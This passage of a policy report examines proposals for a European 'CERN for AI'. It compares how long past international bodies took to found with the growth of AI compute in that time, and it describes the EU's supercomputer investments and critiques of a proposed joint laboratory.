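| Convention in force | September 1954 | 57 |
| Last founders ratify | About February 1955 | 62 |

The agreement and signature dates come from Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. According to CERN, three founders had not yet ratified the convention when it came into force, and they took another five months to do so. Ratification did not hold up everything, because the provisional council did useful work in the meantime, including choosing a site.

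Other bodies were quicker. Intelsat's founders signed about two years after Congress passed the law that began the process. EuroHPC, through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers together, was operating ten months after its formal proposal, as Petropoulos and colleagues point out. Here is how much the computing power of quarterly AI chip sales would grow during such delays, at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year:

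| | Months to found | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | 10 | 2-fold |
| Intelsat | 24 | 6-fold |
| ELDO | 37 | 17-fold |
| CERN | 57 | 78-fold |

A budget negotiated at CERN's pace could be far too small by the time members ratified it. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore prefer a Joint Undertaking, an EU body such as EuroHPC, to a new treaty. But a Joint Undertaking can still be slow to hire. EuroHPC reported only 36 staff in its 2023 accounts and attributed its difficulty in recruiting more to a small administrative team and a shortage of specialists. A frontier AI project would be competing for people whom American companies pay far more.

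### What governments have set up so far

The European Union has gone furthest, but it has mostly paid for computers. In November 2025, Germany had a supercomputer running with 24,000 AI chips, Jupiter, and a French machine, Alice Recoque, was due in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues valued the EU's commitments, including the five planned Gigafactories, at more than €20 billion. Britain has joined EuroHPC, and Canada paid €99.3 million to join the EU's research programme. It is unclear how much of the planned computing capacity was in place by December 2026.

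European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since described its schemes in similar terms. Hoos and Irgens, who help lead a network of European AI laboratories, object that the Gigafactories are a series of supercomputers and that another scheme, AI for Science, is largely a bundle of research grants. They have a stake in the comparison because they have campaigned for a real CERN for AI, but their description is hard to dispute. EuroHPC is a consortium in the sense used here, but its members share machines rather than a model.

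Hoos and Irgens list six features that they think made CERN succeed. The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues has only some of them:

| CERN | Proposed European laboratory |
|---|---|
| A treaty between governments | An EU Joint Undertaking |
| Public money only, and independence from the Commission | Some company money, and possibly a Commission seat on the board |
| A political and a scientific delegate from each member | A political representative, with separate expert advisers |
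| Stable funding for decades | Three years of funding, with a call for longer commitments |
| One main site | One staff hub and up to five computing hubs |
| Researchers who return home with what they learned | The same, except for sensitive work |

Most of these differences come from wanting the laboratory to start quickly and earn money, but they would also make it easier for members to leave. CERN's founders could not give notice for seven years, whereas a government that had promised three years of funding could leave by declining to renew it.

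No government had taken up the more ambitious plans by the summer of 2026, when Leicht wrote that "real sovereign AI has never been tried". His project would begin by taking over government supercomputers from the scientists who now use them. Physicists and climate researchers were promised time on the computers Europe has already bought, so a consortium's first dispute might be with those researchers.
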